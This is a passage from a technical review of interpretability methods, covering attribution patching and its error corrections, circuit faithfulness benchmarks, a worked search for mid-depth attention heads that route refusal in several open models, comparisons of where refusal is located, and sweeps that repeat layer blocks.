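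Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that such fixes address the wrong source of error. They attribute most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch, and little to the patched component itself. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the model's final score as that neuron changes. The score's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature left errors above 750 per cent, worse than with no correction. The experiment is less informative about AtP*, which applies its exact recalculation to attention weights. Zhang and Wang left it out of their main comparison because it works at a different level of detail.

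These errors can change which heads are included in a circuit. Head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 Small helps detect repeated names in the IOI task. Exact patching ranks it 7th, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. A researcher who kept only the 20 heads with the largest estimated effects would leave it out.

A gradient method can also fail completely because of the output measure chosen. Conmy and colleagues, who introduced ACDC, recommended KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the clean run, the distance from the clean output is zero. This is the minimum, so every gradient there is zero, and attribution patching would give every component a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using logit differences and similar task measures.

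### Better estimates

One remedy is to measure the slope at several points instead of one. EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in m different proportions and averages the gradients:

score(e) = (e′ − e) · (1/m) Σ ∇L at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k = 1 to m.

In this formula, e and e′ are the clean and corrupted values on the edge, and z and z′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. With m = 1, the gradient is taken only at the clean prompt, so EAP-IG is the same as EAP. With m = 5, EAP-IG takes five backward passes per prompt pair instead of one, regardless of the number of edges. In Wu and Barez's tests on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, finding and checking a circuit for one question took 4.3 seconds with five steps and 237.5 seconds with 1,000.

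A more exact version of integrated gradients follows each head's own path from its clean value to its corrupted value. It needs separate passes for every head, and Zhang and Wang estimate that it takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with at least 8 billion parameters.

Relevance patching (*RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes how the backward pass treats the non-linear parts of the network. It holds the divisor in each normalisation step constant, treats each activation function as multiplication by a fixed number, and splits the credit equally between two signals that the model multiplies together. These rules discard some of the local slopes that make ordinary gradients unstable. The method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but someone has to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

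Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs. The table gives the correlations for four of their eight models. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates were exactly proportional to the true effects.

| Model | Attention: gradient | Attention: RelP | MLP: gradient | MLP: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
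| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

For a mid-sized model, the Qwen2-7B result in the last row is more relevant than RelP's best-known result, the jump from 0.006 to 0.956 for the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large. It is also much less encouraging. RelP improved on the gradient in Qwen2-7B, but a correlation of 0.622 means that it accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in the MLP effects. The experiment included no other model above 2 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the weaker result was due to size or to something particular to Qwen2-7B.

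### Correcting the errors

Zhang and Wang's own remedy adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

Δ ≈ δ · ∇L(a) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the table of second derivatives, which record how the slopes themselves change. In the example above, the estimate was −1.0. If the true effect were −0.5 and the second-order term came to +0.4, the corrected estimate would be −0.6. A computer can obtain this term without building the whole of H, using one more backward pass. In practice, a corrected estimate took 2.8 times as long as a plain one on Pythia-410M.

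The benefit depends heavily on the task. The errors given here are averages for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the IOI task in Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error from 19.8 to 8.4 per cent, and a version that divides the patch into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5 per cent. On factual prompts in the same model, the error was 53.2 per cent without correction and 48.7 per cent with five steps. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-9B, the error fell only from 60.8 to 56.9 per cent. On the IOI task in Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error, from 22.3 to 47.5 per cent, but five steps reduced it to 18.0 per cent.

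The phrase "one more backward pass" also understates the compute needed, because Zhang and Wang count passes per head and per prompt. On models of 8 billion parameters or more, the single-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task. An exact patch of one head needs only a forward pass, which takes less compute than a backward pass. By that count, patching a doubtful head takes no more compute than correcting its estimate, and it gives the head's true effect.

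Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, worked mainly with MLP neurons, which are too numerous to patch one by one. For each prompt, they patched 256 neurons per layer, made up of the neurons with the largest attribution estimates and a sample spread evenly from the lowest estimate to the highest. Errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign, so the researchers shifted the estimates for all unpatched neurons by the median error in the sample.

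This reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. The reduction was 11 to 24 per cent in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 per cent in Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are 1 per cent of a layer. The procedure took about 1.3 to 2.1 seconds per layer in Gemma-2-9B and 3.5 to 6.5 seconds in Qwen3-32B.

However, in Gemma-2-9B both approaches already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest true effects. The correction mostly improved the scores of minor neurons, which matters much more for a complete profile of a layer than for finding a small circuit.

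Zhang and colleagues also tried to learn each head's typical error from one set of prompts and use it to correct scores on other prompts. On factual prompts, this reduced the error in the heads' average scores by 75 to 79 per cent in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On the IOI task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52 per cent. Where the method helped, they projected that it would save more compute than it used after 500 to 2,700 prompts, which is more than many circuit studies use.

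For heads and MLP blocks, it is often enough to estimate all the scores and then patch only the most promising components exactly. With a shortlist of 50, the 36-layer model would need 50,000 patched runs for 1,000 prompt pairs, about a 24th of the number needed to patch every component. A long shortlist also protects against moderate errors in the estimates. For example, head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 Small, which the estimate ranked 27th, would still be patched.

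### From good scores to good circuits

Even perfectly accurate scores for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit. Each score measures the effect of changing one component in an otherwise intact model, and the effect of changing two components together may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

In the IOI circuit, for example, the four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer later heads away from the repeated name work as a group, and each has a modest score by itself. Gu and colleagues found that EAP dropped some of them when it had to produce a small circuit. Their hybrid method uses EAP only to discard edges that are very unlikely to matter, then runs edge pruning on the rest, and it kept all four heads.

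On one H100 GPU, EAP took 4 seconds, edge pruning 2,921 seconds and the hybrid 1,579 seconds, 46 per cent less than edge pruning. With about 94 per cent of the edges removed, the circuits had logit differences of 3.13, 3.48 and 3.42 respectively. The hybrid therefore closed most of the gap in logit difference between EAP and edge pruning, but it took almost 400 times as long as EAP. Gu and colleagues tested the methods only on GPT-2 Small and the IOI task, so the reduction in time may be different in a model with 60 times as many parameters.

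Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) got worse results from the estimates in *Failure by Interference*. They studied how seven models, from GPT-2 Small to three with about 7 billion parameters, decide how many closing parentheses a line of code needs. In early trials, EAP and similar methods did not produce reasonably faithful circuits, so the researchers went back to full activation patching. To reduce the computation, they patched only attention heads and left every MLP block in the circuit. Their circuits therefore cannot show which MLP blocks the behaviour depends on. The paper gives no figures for the failed trials, so it is hard to tell whether the problem was the scores or the selection of edges.

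The MIB benchmark allows a fairer comparison because it runs competing methods on the same tasks and models. Mueller and colleagues' score for how far the faithfulness f strays from 1, the circuit-model distance, is

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1,

where C_k is the circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges. In practice, the benchmark approximates the integral from a limited number of circuit sizes. A low score means that the circuits match the full model closely, even when they are small. Wu and Barez chose EAP-IG for their own work because MIB had found it the most effective method. The ranking favours averaged gradients over a single gradient, but it predates the corrections of 2026. Zhang and Wang report that their second-order term also improves faithfulness on MIB's measures.

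A method that ranks first on a benchmark can still find a poor circuit for a particular prompt. Wu and Barez applied EAP-IG to individual multiple-choice astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its circuits did better than randomly chosen ones only once they included about 100,000 edges, 26 per cent of the total. Adding more steps to the gradient average did not help. Averaging over many prompts of the same kind normally hides this weakness, since an edge that scores highly on one prompt by chance will usually score lower on the next.

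The formula for f is also unstable on questions like these. On one marketing question, the full model scored −0.04, the model given the corrupted question −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. The circuit's f was 2.15 because the denominator was so small. Wu and Barez therefore use 1 − |1 − f| and set negative results to zero. A score of 1 still means a perfect match.

They then reworded each question several times, built a circuit from each version's edge scores, and kept the circuit that best reproduced the model's answer to the original question. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this produced circuits of 5,000 edges, 0.3 per cent of the total, with an average score of 0.4. EAP-IG on the original wording did not reach that score even with 300,000 edges. The score is modest, since random circuits on such questions score 0.1 to 0.2, but it shows that the model contained small circuits with some explanatory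 power that the best-ranked scoring method had missed.

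## A search worked through: the step from recognising a topic to refusing it

Researchers who look for a circuit usually combine several tests, because different tests pick out different kinds of component. Frank studied refusal in Qwen3-8B and two smaller open models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen3-8B alone, the top head was in layer 35, 22 or 17, depending on the test. In Frank's explanation, a head in layer 17 starts the move towards refusal, and later heads strengthen the signal and write it to the output.

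### Recognising a topic without refusing

The search grew out of an earlier experiment on topics that are politically sensitive in China. Frank trained simple classifiers to tell sensitive prompts from neutral ones by the activations inside four models. At the best layer they were right 94 to 99 per cent of the time, even on topics that their training had not included. (The new topics were an important check. Classifiers trained on arbitrary labels could also reach 100 per cent, but they fell to chance on unfamiliar topics.)

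All four models therefore had information that a topic was sensitive, but they responded very differently. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94 per cent of its answers, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately 88 per cent of the time and refused the other 12 per cent. Some further computation must turn recognition into a response. Frank calls this step "policy routing" and searched for the heads responsible for it.

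The search needs pairs of prompts that differ only in sensitivity. For example, a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 is paired with a control, the same question about the Berlin Wall. The political set has 120 pairs, eight for each of 15 topics. A second set has 120 pairs, each matching a harmful request with a harmless one of the same form. In Qwen3-8B, Frank made the first rankings on 24 of the political pairs and repeated the main measurements on all 120.

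### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) calculates what each head itself adds to the score of a token. To apply it to refusal, Frank defined a direction

d = (average output vector of a set of refusal tokens) − (output vector of the first word of the control answer),

where a token's output vector is its row in the matrix that produces the scores. A head's DLA is then

(x_s − x_c) · d,

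where x_s and x_c are the head's outputs on the sensitive and the control prompt, after the model's final rescaling step. If a head favours refusal over the ordinary answer by 0.30 on the sensitive prompt and by 0.10 on the control, its score is 0.20.

Doing this for all 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B takes two forward passes per pair, plus a short generated answer to each control prompt. The top head on the 24 pairs was L35.H25, in the last layer. L17.H17, which later tests identified as the probable starting point, ranked 149th on the 24 pairs and 292nd on the 120. It contributed less than 1 per cent of the total. Frank also tried four closely related definitions of d, and L17.H17's rank stayed between 277th and 314th.

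DLA is a risky filter because heads that act mainly through later heads score low on it. A researcher who tested only the top 50 heads in this ranking would have missed L17.H17.

The top of the ranking also depended on the prompts. Frank resampled the 24 pairs 2,000 times and compared each new top ten with the original. He measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, and the average was 0.66. Two lists that share eight of their ten heads have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67.

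### Directional intervention

DLA is a calculation on an undisturbed model, so it cannot show that a head causes anything. The directional intervention changes the head's activation. It starts from a fixed direction in the residual stream that separates sensitive prompts from controls. For each candidate head, Frank found q, the direction in the head's own activation that comes closest to producing this direction in the stream. The intervention then replaces the activation z at every token position with

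z′ = z − 5(z · q)q.

Subtracting (z · q)q once would remove the head's signal along q. Subtracting it five times reverses the signal and makes it four times as large. That makes small effects easier to see, but it may put the head into a state that no real prompt produces.

To measure the result, Frank had the model write a short answer to the control prompt and then calculated how unlikely that same answer was after the sensitive prompt:

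ℓ = −(1/n) Σ log P(token j | the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens).

The sum runs over the n tokens of the answer, and the unit is the nat, which is based on the natural logarithm. If a head helps steer the model away from an ordinary answer, reversing its signal should lower ℓ. The measurement needs only one forward pass because the model does not have to write a new answer after every intervention.

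In Qwen3-8B, heads in layers 22 and 23 had the largest effects. On the 24 pairs, L22.H7 closed 8.8 per cent of the gap in ℓ between the sensitive and the control prompt. L17.H17 came sixth, at 1.8 per cent. This ranking was steadier than the DLA ranking, with an average top-ten overlap of 0.92. The three strongest heads were the same on 32 and 120 pairs, but about half of the heads ranked 7th to 20th changed with the prompts. L17.H17 ranked just above this unstable range.

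### Activation interchange

Frank then took the ten heads with the largest directional effects and swapped their activations between the two prompts of each pair. This is activation patching in both directions, applied at every token position that the prompts have in common. With s for the sensitive prompt, c for the control and G = ℓ(s) − ℓ(c) for the gap between them,

necessity = [ℓ(s) − ℓ(s, with the head's activation from c)] / G,

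sufficiency = [ℓ(c, with the head's activation from s) − ℓ(c)] / G.

Suppose the control answer has ℓ = 1 after its own prompt and ℓ = 3 after the sensitive one, so that G = 2. If giving the head its control activation lowers ℓ from 3 to 2.9, necessity is 5 per cent. If giving it the sensitive activation raises ℓ from 1 to 1.02, sufficiency is 1 per cent. Unlike the directional intervention, this test uses only activations that the head actually produces.

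Frank calls a head with both necessity and sufficiency a gate, since it can start the process as well as contribute to it, and a head with some necessity but little sufficiency an amplifier. Among the ten candidates in Qwen3-8B, L17.H17 had the strongest combination, with a necessity of 1.13 per cent and a sufficiency of 0.34 per cent on the 120 pairs. To test whether this was due to chance, Frank randomly flipped the signs of the measured effects 10,000 times. No head in any draw had a product of average necessity and average sufficiency as large as the one measured for L17.H17.

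The heads' attention patterns fit these roles. The gate attends mainly to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on controls. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, so they probably respond to a signal already in the residual stream. The signal that marks a topic as sensitive forms in layers 15 and 16, just before the gate.

### Knocking out the gate

If the later heads amplify a signal from the gate, they should contribute less to refusal without that signal. Frank set the output of L17.H17 to zero and recalculated the DLA of six heads in layers 22 and 23. Five of the six scores fell. The largest drop was 0.028, for L22.H7, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.020 to 0.037. The smallest was 0.002, for L23.H3, and its interval only just excluded zero. The sixth score, for L22.H6, rose by 0.018.

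A smaller test on 20 pairs compared the gate with ten random heads at similar depths. Knocking out the gate suppressed the later heads by 10.5 per cent on average. Knocking out the random heads one at a time suppressed the later heads by 3.9 per cent on average and by 7.7 per cent in the worst case. The gate had a larger effect than any of the ten, but not by a wide margin.

The table gives the results for all three models on 120 pairs. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers.

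| Model | Gate | Relative depth | Necessity | Sufficiency | Strongest head in the directional test | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | L17.H17 | 47% | 1.13% | 0.34% | L22.H7 | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini (32 layers) | L13.H7 | 41% | 3.37% | 3.31% | L13.H7 | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | L13.H2 | 50% | 8.45% | 1.34% | L13.H2 | 2 of 3 |

All three gates are at mid-depth. (Frank gives 33 per cent for Phi-4-mini, but the model would need about 39 layers for that to be right.) In the two smaller models, the same head ranked first in both the directional test and the interchange, so the choice of gate depended less on which test was used.

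The knockout results are more mixed than the last column suggests. Of the 14 later heads in the three models, ten weakened, one showed no clear change and three grew stronger, one in each model. In Phi-4-mini the head that grew stronger was L16.H13, which Frank elsewhere calls the model's top amplifier. In a simple chain from gate to amplifier, knocking out the gate would weaken the amplifier. The head may be compensating for the loss of the gate, as happened in the IOI circuit, or it may receive most of its signal from somewhere else.

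In Gemma-2-2B, Frank also measured two heads in layers before the gate, which provides a check on the method because these heads cannot depend on the gate. Their scores still changed by up to 0.001, because removing the gate alters the final rescaling step. The scores of the two later heads that weakened fell by 0.005 and 0.010, far too much for a rescaling effect of that size to explain.

### Weaknesses in the argument

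Frank ran interchange tests on only ten of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads, so L17.H17 is the best of those ten but may not be the best in the model. The first screen would have excluded a head with strong necessity and sufficiency but a weak directional effect. In one of nine further models that Frank screened less fully, a different first screen found a head with higher necessity.

Compute is not a very good reason for stopping at ten. Frank estimates that interchange takes about four forward passes for each head on each prompt pair. Covering all 1,152 heads and 120 pairs would therefore take 552,960 passes, or about three hours at the rate of 50 short prompts a second assumed earlier for exact patching.

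The search also left out the MLP blocks, except in side experiments. These blocks supply about 23 per cent of the direct attribution on the 120 political pairs and about 61 per cent on prompts that all concern one topic. In a separate interchange test, which measured an internal signal for sensitive content instead of ℓ, the strongest MLP layers scored 5.2 to 8.7 and the gate scored about 2. Some difference is expected because a whole MLP block is much bigger than one head, but a circuit made only of heads probably still omits a large part of the mechanism.

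A more serious problem is that ℓ does not measure refusal itself. By an automated count, Qwen3-8B refused only nine of the 120 political prompts, eight of them about Tiananmen Square. (In another run, two human raters counted 22 and 44 refusals.) An answer about the Berlin Wall is an unlikely reply to a question about Tiananmen Square whether or not the model refuses. The gap G therefore includes the difference between the two subjects, and a head that only passed on the topic of the question could show both necessity and sufficiency. L17.H17 attends to the sensitive word, which fits that explanation as well as Frank's. The knockout is better evidence for a link to refusal, because DLA measures the push towards refusal tokens.

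A head can have a real effect on these internal measures without changing what the model writes. Phi-4-mini's gate had by far the highest sufficiency of the three. When Frank intervened on that head alone, human raters judged 32 of 33 answers to be refusals, compared with 33 of 33 without the intervention. With so few answers, the true drop could be as large as 15 percentage points, but a head that determined the response on its own would have had a much bigger effect. Intervening on five heads in layer 13 or seven in layer 16 each left 30 of 33 refusals. Only groups of heads spread over several layers made a clear difference, so the control of refusal in Phi-4-mini must be spread out in the same way.

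In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on all the selected groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, by an automated measure. For Qwen3-8B, Frank reports no test of whether knocking out the gate changes the written answers.

The internal measures also predicted individual answers poorly. For 96 of the Phi-4-mini responses, Frank compared the change in an internal signal for sensitive content with the raters' verdicts. The correlation was 0.43 across all interventions together, but −0.09 once differences between the interventions were removed, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.22. The signal could be used to distinguish strong interventions from weak ones, but not to predict which prompts would get a different response.

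These results support the claim that each model has a mid-depth head that affects the measured signal and that several later heads partly depend on. The word "gate" implies more than this. It is still unknown whether that head is the most important one or whether it decides any actual refusal.

### Different answers for the same model

Other studies from 2026 place refusal in quite different layers. Part of the disagreement must come from the methods, since Frank's own tests on a single model gave the top rank to heads at 97, 61 and 47 per cent of depth. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, is useful for comparing methods across research groups because three studies used it or models derived from it.

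Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, applied EAP-IG, the averaged-gradient method, to the output channels of the MLP blocks. They ranked the channels from all layers together and kept the top 15 or 20 per cent. In the six Llama and Gemma models they studied, the selected channels were dense in the early layers and the final layer and sparse in the middle. This is almost the opposite of what Frank's gates would lead us to expect.

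The design of the experiment may explain much of this pattern. The search excluded attention heads, so it could not have found a gate like Frank's. The clean and corrupted runs also contained the same harmful request, followed by the opening words of a refusal in one run and of a compliant answer in the other. The scores therefore show which channels help the model continue a refusal that has already begun. Early layers have to process the different opening words and the last layer has to choose the next word, so both would score highly even if the decision to refuse happened elsewhere.

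Kasliwal and colleagues also tested the selected channels by using them to strengthen refusal. With changes confined to those channels, Llama-3.1-8B refused 83.6 per cent of harmful requests about crime and 2.6 per cent of harmless requests. It refused 86.0 and 15.4 per cent respectively when changes were allowed in all the MLP output weights. Selecting channels clearly helped to make the new refusals more precise, but this doesn't show that the model's existing refusals come from those channels.

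A method based on weights gives a different location. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. They tested a pair of Llama models and a pair of 28-layer models based on Qwen. Each test used up to 30 requests that only the safety-trained model had refused. On one test set, the Llama hybrid refused 21 of 30 requests when they copied all the MLP weights, and five when they copied all the attention weights.

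They then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and, at each step, added the block that gave the most refusals. In all six searches, three for each pair of models, the first block added was layers 8 to 11. These layers are at 25 to 34 per cent of depth in the Llama model and 29 to 39 per cent in the Qwen-based one, so they straddle the lower limit of mid-depth.

Copying weights identifies where safety training made changes that also work in the other model. If safety training reuses an existing attention head, that head has nearly the same weights in both models, so copying it changes almost nothing. The gate could therefore still be an attention head, even though the searches favoured MLP weights. The blocks also interacted. In five of the six searches, adding another block sometimes reduced the number of refusals, so the order in which blocks were selected does not reliably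 rank their contributions.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested at what depth the decision to refuse is settled. He or she patched activations from a harmless request into the run on a matching harmful one, one layer at a time, and measured an internal refusal signal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the patch shifted the signal consistently at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the decision is settled before the halfway point of this model's layers.

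For Llama-3.1-8B, the candidate locations are the early and final MLP channels, the MLP weights in layers 8 to 11, and some point before layer 16. These findings are compatible because they concern, respectively, how a refusal continues, what safety training changed, and when the decision is settled. A single mechanism could have a different location for each.

### The same method on different models

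The models also differ. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied refusals of unsafe requests together with refusals of questions the model cannot answer, such as those about invented people. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B by the same recipe to produce both kinds of refusal. They then used 213 sets of four matched prompts to calculate a direction common to both kinds, and scored each head by how far its output lay along that direction.

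In the Llama and Qwen models, the top five heads were concentrated in the last fifth of the network. In Gemma-2-9B, they were spread between 12 and 60 per cent of the network's depth. The prompts, training recipe and scoring were the same, so the difference must come mainly from the models.

The late heads in Llama and Qwen are still poor candidates for the start of the process, because the score, like DLA, favours heads that write a signal over heads that trigger it. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were also most similar at 25 to 50 per cent of depth, well before the top heads in those two models. This fits Frank's account of an early trigger and later writers, though Son and colleagues did not test for a trigger.

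The weight-copying experiments show a similar difference between models. When Zong and colleagues copied the first half of the safety-trained Llama model, including its attention weights, the resulting hybrid refused 18 of 30 requests on one test set. Copying the second half produced no refusals. In the Qwen-based pair, copying the first half produced eight refusals and copying the second half produced nine.

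In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson's patches still shifted the refusal signal at layer 16, so refusal seems to be settled later than in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same number of layers. The signal came from many components. One head, L16.H23, accounted for 11.7 per cent of the heads' specific contribution to it, the top ten for 45 per cent, and the top 67 for 80 per cent. MLP blocks supplied 38 per cent of everything written to the signal. The top ten heads were all in layers 11 to 16, or 34 to 50 per cent of depth, but the measurement was taken at layer 16, so heads in later layers could not have appeared on the list.

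GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, is harder still to map. Reblitz-Richardson derived directions from the end of the prompt and from the model's written reasoning, but none accounted for refusal on a varied set of new requests. This is a problem for any method that begins with one direction, including Frank's directional intervention and Son and colleagues' head scores. For such a model, a list of heads that write along the chosen direction could be accurate but explain little about why the model refuses.

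The location can also depend on what the model is refusing. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT, which has 42 layers. In one, the model refuses harmful requests, and in the other it refuses to reveal details such as the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. Khindkar and Povarova found a separate direction for each kind, about 75 degrees apart. They disabled the learned features most closely tied to each at three depths, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 5 for how far they complied.

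For harmful requests, the average score changed by only 0.05 at layer 9, but by 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. For questions about the model itself, it changed by 0.35 at layer 9 and by 0.20 at each of the later layers. The results for questions about the model are uncertain, because each test had only 10 to 20 prompts and the interval for the change at layer 20 included zero. The results for harmful requests are clearer. A search confined to layer 9 would have found almost nothing about these requests, even though the model refused all of them.

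## Finding layer blocks by running them twice

People who modify open models often search for important layers by making the model run a block of consecutive layers twice and checking whether its answers improve. This requires no paired prompts or gradients, and the weights stay the same. For example, if a 64-layer model repeats layers 26 to 33, the residual stream goes from layer 33 back into layer 26, passes through the same eight layers again and then continues to layer 34. Each token then takes 72 layer passes instead of 64.

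A full sweep tries every possible block. A model with N layers has N(N + 1)/2 of them, which is 2,080 for 64 layers and 666 for 36 layers. The average block is (N + 2)/3 layers long, or 22 layers in a 64-layer model, so running it twice adds about a third to the model's compute.

The number of candidate blocks is not very large, but the model has to write out answers to the test questions for each one, whereas most patching experiments measure a single token. Testing 2,080 blocks on 32 questions requires 66,560 answers. *One Layer, +12%*, a 2026 blog post from Austin's Nerdy Things, reports that testing all 666 blocks of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, plus the unmodified model, took about nine hours on one RTX 3090 gaming card, or 49 seconds each. That time includes the savings from abandoning any block whose first two answers were garbage.

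### Repeated layers in Qwen2-72B and Qwen3.5-27B

*LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes how a version of Qwen2-72B with seven of its middle layers repeated reached first place in mid-2024 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. David Noel Ng, who blogs as dnhkng, chose the layers using a few hard arithmetic problems and questions about emotions rather than the leaderboard's own tests, so the result was not simply due to tuning on them.

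dnhkng, in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, adds that repeating one layer did nothing and repeating too many made the model worse. Only blocks of about seven layers worked. He concluded that training creates "discrete functional circuits" that work only when kept whole.

In March 2026 dnhkng repeated the search on the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. The search used 16 sums, with partial credit for correct digits, and 16 social scenes in which the model rates the strength of four emotions from 0 to 10. The best single block, layers 24 to 34, raised the maths score by 0.12 and the emotion score by 0.09, a total of 0.21.

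He then looked for combinations of blocks with a beam search, which adds one block at a time and keeps only the 24 best combinations at each stage. The search tested 3,024 candidates before reaching its 14-hour time limit. That is about 17 seconds each, although the post also says that an evaluation takes minutes. At that speed, testing all 2,080 single blocks would take just under ten hours on the same machine, which is much more powerful than an RTX 3090. The best combination had four blocks, made the model 48 per cent deeper and gained 0.24.

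Sixteen questions of each kind are too few to rank thousands of candidates reliably, so dnhkng re-measured 397 of the leading ones on 120 sums and 139 social scenes. The table shows the four that scored higher than every smaller candidate.

| Repeated layers | Extra layers | Maths gain | Emotion gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| 31–33 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.097 | 0.118 |
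| 30–34 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| 26–33 | 8 | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.129 |

No larger candidate gained more than 0.129 on the large test, so the block that gained 0.21 on the small test must have gained at least 0.08 less on the large one. Some drop is normal after picking the highest of thousands of noisy scores. The larger maths set also had a smaller share of cube roots, so the two totals are not quite comparable.

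dnhkng reads the table as evidence of a core unit around layers 30 to 34 that performs a complete reasoning operation. But layer 33 alone provides 87 per cent of the largest gain, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a circuit works only when kept whole. The maths gain of 0.028 is worth about three correct answers out of 120, and the post gives no margin of error. Most of the total comes from the emotion ratings, which could improve simply because the model starts giving slightly higher or lower numbers.

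Repeating a single layer also helped the smaller model. Austin's Nerdy Things used the same 32 search questions on Qwen3-4B and found that 14 of 35 single-layer repeats beat the unmodified model. Repeating layer 21 raised the combined score by 11.9 per cent. Repeating layers 14 to 35 gave the largest gain, 14.0 per cent, but took 22 times as many extra layer passes. The blogger suggests that single layers can be useful alone in small models because their layers are less specialised. But repeating layer 33 alone also helped the 27-billion-parameter model, so size may have little to do with it.

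### Predicting the block from activations

Panuganti (2026) tries to avoid the sweep altogether with *CircuitProbe*. The method runs 10 to 50 short texts through a model once and records, among other things, how much each layer changes the residual stream. It gives each block two scores. The stability score favours blocks whose layers all make changes of similar size, especially if they come just after layers that make much larger changes. The anomaly score favours blocks that make unusually large changes. CircuitProbe rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and ranks each block by the higher one.

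This takes up to five minutes on an ordinary processor. Panuganti says a sweep takes 7 to 25 GPU-hours in one place and 15 to 30 in another, and claims a speed-up of 1,000 to 10,000 times. A five-minute run is only 84 to 300 times faster than a sweep of 7 to 25 hours, though the ratio is larger for the smallest models, where a run takes about 15 seconds.

The sweep in this comparison was also slow. For a 40-layer model, it covers only about 110 blocks of three to five layers, so 15 to 30 hours works out to 8 to 16 minutes per block. Each block needed a new model file and a server restart. The Qwen3-4B sweep avoided this by loading the model once and changing only the order in which it called the layers.

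In all nine models tested, CircuitProbe predicted one useful block in roughly the first quarter of the layers and another in the last 15 per cent. Its scores are likely to favour these positions because a model's first few layers change the residual stream erratically before it settles, and its last layers usually make the largest changes. The predictions hardly varied with the language of the texts or with whether the texts involved reasoning. Panuganti takes this to mean that reasoning circuits are a fixed property of the model, but it could equally mean that the scores measure something unrelated to reasoning.

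The direct checks are difficult to assess because the text and the table of predictions give different positions:

| Model | Block in the text | Block in the table of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | layers 3–5 (tested as the top prediction) | layers 6–10 |
| Mistral-7B | layers 2–4 (tested as the top prediction) | layers 3–5 |
| Phi-4 | layers 6–10 (already known from a sweep) | layers 5–9 |

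For the two 7-billion-parameter models, Panuganti tested blocks of three and five layers, starting at every fifth layer. The blocks named in the text fit starting points of 3, 8, 13 and so on for Qwen, and 2, 7, 12 and so on for Mistral. If the sweeps used those starting points, they never included the blocks in the table. The paper also says that moving a block by a single layer destroys the benefit, which contradicts its counting a prediction as successful if it is within two layers of the best block.

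In Mistral-7B, repeating layers 2 to 4 raised accuracy on a short reasoning test from 29.4 to 70.6 per cent. The test probably had 17 questions, since all its percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, which would make the gain seven answers. On a broader test of 250 questions, the model did worse with the layers repeated.

| Model | Unmodified | With repeated block | Change in correct answers out of 250 |
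|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

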